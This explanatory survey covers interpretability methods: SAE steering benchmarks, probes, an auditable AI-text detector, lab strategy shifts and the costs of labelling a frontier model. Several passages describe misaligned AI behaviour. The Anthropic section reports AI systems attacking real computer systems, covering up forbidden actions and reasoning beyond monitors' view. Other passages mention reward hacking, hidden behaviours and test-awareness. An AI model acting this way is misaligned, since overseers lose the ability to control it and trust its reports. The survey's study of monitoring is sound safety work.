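*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares ways to make a model bring a given concept into its answers. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a steered model gets no credit for repeating "baseball" instead of answering the question.

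In AxBench, the best way to steer a model was prompting, where a language model writes an instruction telling the subject model always to include the concept. Fine-tuning came second, and SAE features were not competitive. AxBench also tests whether a method can detect a concept in text. Difference-of-means directions, computed much as in the emotion work, were among the best methods on this test and again beat SAEs.

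Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs because it took each feature's label from Neuronpedia. A feature with the wrong label will fail a steering test even if it steers well towards something else. They labelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users had tagged each post with topics such as "baseball". They gave a feature a tag as its label if it was active on many posts with that tag and few without it. They then dropped features with little direct effect on the output, kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag, and chose a steering strength for each pair. They say AxBench used one strength for every feature.

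With these changes, SAE features came close to LoRA, the fine-tuning method, but still scored below prompting. This shows that poor labels and settings had hidden some of what SAEs can do. A user may still not find a good feature for a given concept, because the method starts with whatever the SAE contains and keeps the pairs that match best. The method also needs tagged text, and someone who has that could compute a difference of means instead.

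Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting has an unfair advantage, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That makes prompting the right first choice for ordinary use, but it may fail when a model suspects that it is being tested, because telling the model otherwise may only make it more suspicious. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes work on this problem that succeeded by using the difference between the activations on a single pair of prompts, without a dictionary of features.

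### Tasks in which people need to read the labels

Unlike ordinary probes and prompts, labelled features can help when nobody knows what to look for. While preparing their harmful-intent data, Smith and colleagues found with SAE probes that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. A probe could have told the prompts apart by the bracket instead of the meaning. The researchers corrected the data before comparing the methods, which probably helped the ordinary probes too.

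Kantamneni and colleagues used feature labels to repair a probe that relied on eight features to detect the phrase "living room". A language model ranked the features by reading their labels, placing one for mentions of living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top feature modestly improved performance on unfamiliar text in this task and one other. A third task seemed to need all eight features. The team also found that ordinary probes could expose faults in the data, so finding such faults does not require an SAE.

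Google DeepMind thinks such uses suit interpretability, which is good at producing unexpected qualitative insights without being complete or precise. In one of its examples, a study ran an open model on other models' chat replies, compared which SAE features were active, and found that Grok 4 was unusually cautious.

Shone and Dunlap give a more worrying example, using neurons to study "unlearning" methods. These methods are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the unlearned models with its counterpart in the original, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The model's score on a test of that knowledge would have fallen in either case. They also found that neurons helped an auditor discover behaviours that researchers had hidden in fine-tuned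 models.

These successes also need to be compared with baselines. Marks's team found that ordinary semantic search through the training data did well in an auditing game where SAEs had seemed impressive. Natural language autoencoders beat other tools in the auditing game described in the last section, but auditors without the training data still lost most of the time.

### A text detector that shows its evidence

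Sometimes a readable label is part of what the user needs. A student accused of handing in an AI-written essay can't contest a score of 0.97 that comes with no explanation. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, October 2026) presents detectors in which every input has a written description.

One team took SAE features from four layers of Gemma 2 2B and had a small Gemini model describe each one from 10 documents. The same model then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to 50 documents. The team kept only features whose predicted and real responses had a rank correlation of at least 0.7, and trained a linear classifier on those. To explain one of the classifier's decisions, the team can list the features that contributed most to it, with their descriptions.

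The table shows the share of AI-written texts that each of four detectors caught while wrongly flagging 5% of human texts. The first column uses text similar to the training data, and the other two use less familiar text.

| Detector | COLING, familiar | COLING, final test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned to detect AI text | 98.9% | 53.2% | 74.9% |
| Counts of punctuation, grammar and function words | 36.2% | 33.6% | 43.6% |
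| Labelled features of the original Gemma | 81.4% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Labelled features of the fine-tuned Gemma | 96.7% | 49.1% | 64.5% |

The third detector did worse than the fine-tuned model on familiar text but much better on other text. Removing the features with poor labels made the detector easier to understand, and lowered its performance by about five percentage points on familiar text and almost not at all on the rest.

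It is less clear that the robustness comes from the SAE. The fine-tuned model did badly on unfamiliar text, and so did features taken from it, which suggests that fine-tuning was the problem. The paper's baselines don't include the obvious comparison, an ordinary linear probe on the original Gemma's activations. Even if that probe did equally well, though, the student couldn't learn from it which habits of style had counted against the essay.

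### Why two large teams changed direction

After its 2025 results, the Google DeepMind team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. It thought the field had invested too much in them, though it expected them to remain helpful for exploring puzzling behaviour. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader change, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly and measuring progress on concrete tasks.

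The DeepMind team argues that many important questions don't require a complete explanation. If a model puts a security flaw into critical code, for example, investigators need to know whether it was scheming or confused, and evidence about that one action may be enough. The team has chosen not to depend on proving that a model would never scheme, which is a much harder problem. It also favours probes as monitors because they reuse numbers that the model has already computed, so running them on every reply takes very little extra computation. A probe can then pass suspicious cases to a slower, more resource-intensive investigation.

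Anthropic made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. The team's two main applications are monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

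Lindsey's first reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If developers can no longer catch problems by reading what a model writes, they need tools that read its activations. The second reason is that there is more misbehaviour to investigate. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and the public needs an explanation it can follow.

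These are reasons of urgency. They don't imply that complete decomposition is impossible, only that a safety team can't wait for it.

### The case for continuing with full decomposition

Goodfire is the most prominent group still working towards complete explanations. Cammarata argues that the results were poor because researchers studied an approximation of the network instead of the network itself. If most neurons are readable, as Cammarata believes, researchers can follow data through the network itself and have AI agents run many experiments on it. Cammarata reports similar findings in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Goodfire's parameter decomposition has the same aim, and the edit to the model's emoticons showed that one component's label could correctly predict the effect of changing that component.

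Tigges and colleagues provide some support beyond the accuracy figure given earlier. They switched off a neuron, then replaced its strong activations with ones that a language model had predicted from the neuron's description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. They also used descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Both tests are harder to pass with a vague label than a test of telling active passages from random ones.

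Marks recalls that many people valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan to list everything a model represents and check the list for danger. The list would have to be complete to rule out a bad motive, though a partial one could reveal it. Marks never relied on this plan, and thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. DeepMind's experience suggests that such a version is, at least for generating hypotheses.

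testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether Goodfire's methods work on models with unpublished architectures, though the post expects at least part of the work to transfer. Goodfire hasn't staked everything on full decomposition either. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect cheating in real time, which is the kind of work that DeepMind and Anthropic now favour.

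### The cost of labelling a frontier model

The leading labs don't publish the sizes of their models, so any estimate has to start with an invented one. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, nearly all of them in its MLP blocks, and a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. In the usual modern design, each neuron has two lists of input weights and one list of output weights, each as long as the stream, or 30,000 weights in all. The number of neurons is then

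2,000,000,000,000 / 30,000 ≈ 67 million.

With separate labels for positive and negative activations, the model needs about 133 million labels.

The table's other assumption is a price per million tokens of $0.30 for a cheap model and $3 for a strong one, as a rough stand-in for current prices. EleutherAI's reported test costs work out at about $0.35 per million tokens for Llama 3.1 70B and $3.20 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the real price is half what the table assumes, the total cost will also be half as high.

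| Work done for each label | Tokens | Price per million | Cost per label | Cost of 133 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write it once | 1,000 | $0.30 | $0.0003 | $40,000 |
| Also test it on 100 passages | 18,000 | $0.30 | $0.0054 | $720,000 |
| Test it on 3,100 passages instead | 528,000 | $0.30 | $0.16 | $21 million |
| Have an agent test and revise it | 758,000 | $3 | $2.27 | $303 million |

The token counts come from the methods described in earlier sections. The third row includes the 3,000 random passages needed to check a label for a rare feature, and the fourth is based on how many tokens the agent DAFI used.

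Labelling learned features would cost more because there are more of them. SAEs with 16 million features at each of 60 layers would have 960 million features in total, about seven times as many parts, so writing and briefly testing the labels would cost around $5 million. Training the SAEs would cost extra. Researchers must also run the subject model on enough text to find examples for each part. Running it on 10 billion tokens would cost $30,000 at $3 per million tokens. Storing every activation would be impractical, so the system would have to select examples during the run.

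Any large lab can therefore afford a first draft of the labels. Testing every label carefully would be expensive but feasible, though it would make more sense to label everything cheaply and use agents only on the parts that matter to an investigation. Even a perfect list of labels would not explain how the parts work together.

### How many labels would be wrong, and how to check

The share of wrong labels depends on the type of part and on what the label claims. In the DECODE study, researchers judged only about half of the features in one SAE to be well explained. Goodfire's figures for neurons are far better, but 95% accuracy against random text can still mean low precision when a neuron is rarely active. For a neuron strongly active in 1% of passages, only about 16% of the passages the judge picks out would strongly activate it. The two studies of Gemma 2 suggest that a label based on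 inputs will mislead more often than not if a reader takes it as a description of the part's effect on the output.

Planners can reasonably assume that between a tenth and a half of cheap labels will be wrong or miss an important condition, though no study has measured this for a frontier model. At a tenth, 133 million labels would include about 13 million bad ones.

People can estimate the share of wrong labels from a small random sample, because the precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of labels. If 10% of a random sample of 400 labels are wrong, the true share is probably between 7% and 13%. The DECODE study sorted about 100 features in two hours, so one person could check 400 in a working day. Two people should check the same sample separately.

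A plain random sample of features can still mislead because, as Smith and colleagues warn, averaging over features ignores how often each one is active. Suppose a tenth of the features account for 80% of all activity, and half of their labels are wrong, compared with 5% for the rest. Then 9.5% of all labels are wrong (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5%), but someone reading the labels on actual text would meet a wrong one 41% of the time (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5%). Auditors should therefore draw a second sample in which each feature's chance of being picked is proportional to its activity.

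Neither sample would include many of the labels that matter most for safety. If 50 parts out of 133 million have labels about deception, a sample of 400 will almost certainly contain none of them. People should check all 50 by hand, using steering and ablation as well as reading. They should also run the model on known examples of deception and look for active parts whose labels don't mention it, because a search of the labels would miss them.

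### Which method suits which purpose

| Purpose | Try first | When to use something else |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a known property | A linear probe on labelled examples | Neurons chosen by their labels, if there are no examples |
| Change the style or topic of the output | A prompt | A difference-of-means direction or fine-tuning, if prompting fails or would reveal a test |
| Study a named concept, such as an emotion | A difference-of-means direction, with the checks listed earlier | SAE features, if the concept may have parts that nobody has named |
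| Find an unknown cause of strange behaviour | Reading transcripts and searching the training data | SAE features, neurons or a verbalizer, to suggest causes that other tests can confirm |
| Find out what fine-tuning changed | Comparing the outputs of the two models | Comparing their neurons, or verbalizing the difference in activations |
| Give people a decision they can contest | A simple classifier on features with well-tested labels | Word and grammar counts, if they are accurate enough |
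| Edit one mechanism | Fine-tuning on examples | Parameter components, if the model is small and the edit must be traceable |
| Rule out any hidden goal | No current method can do this | |
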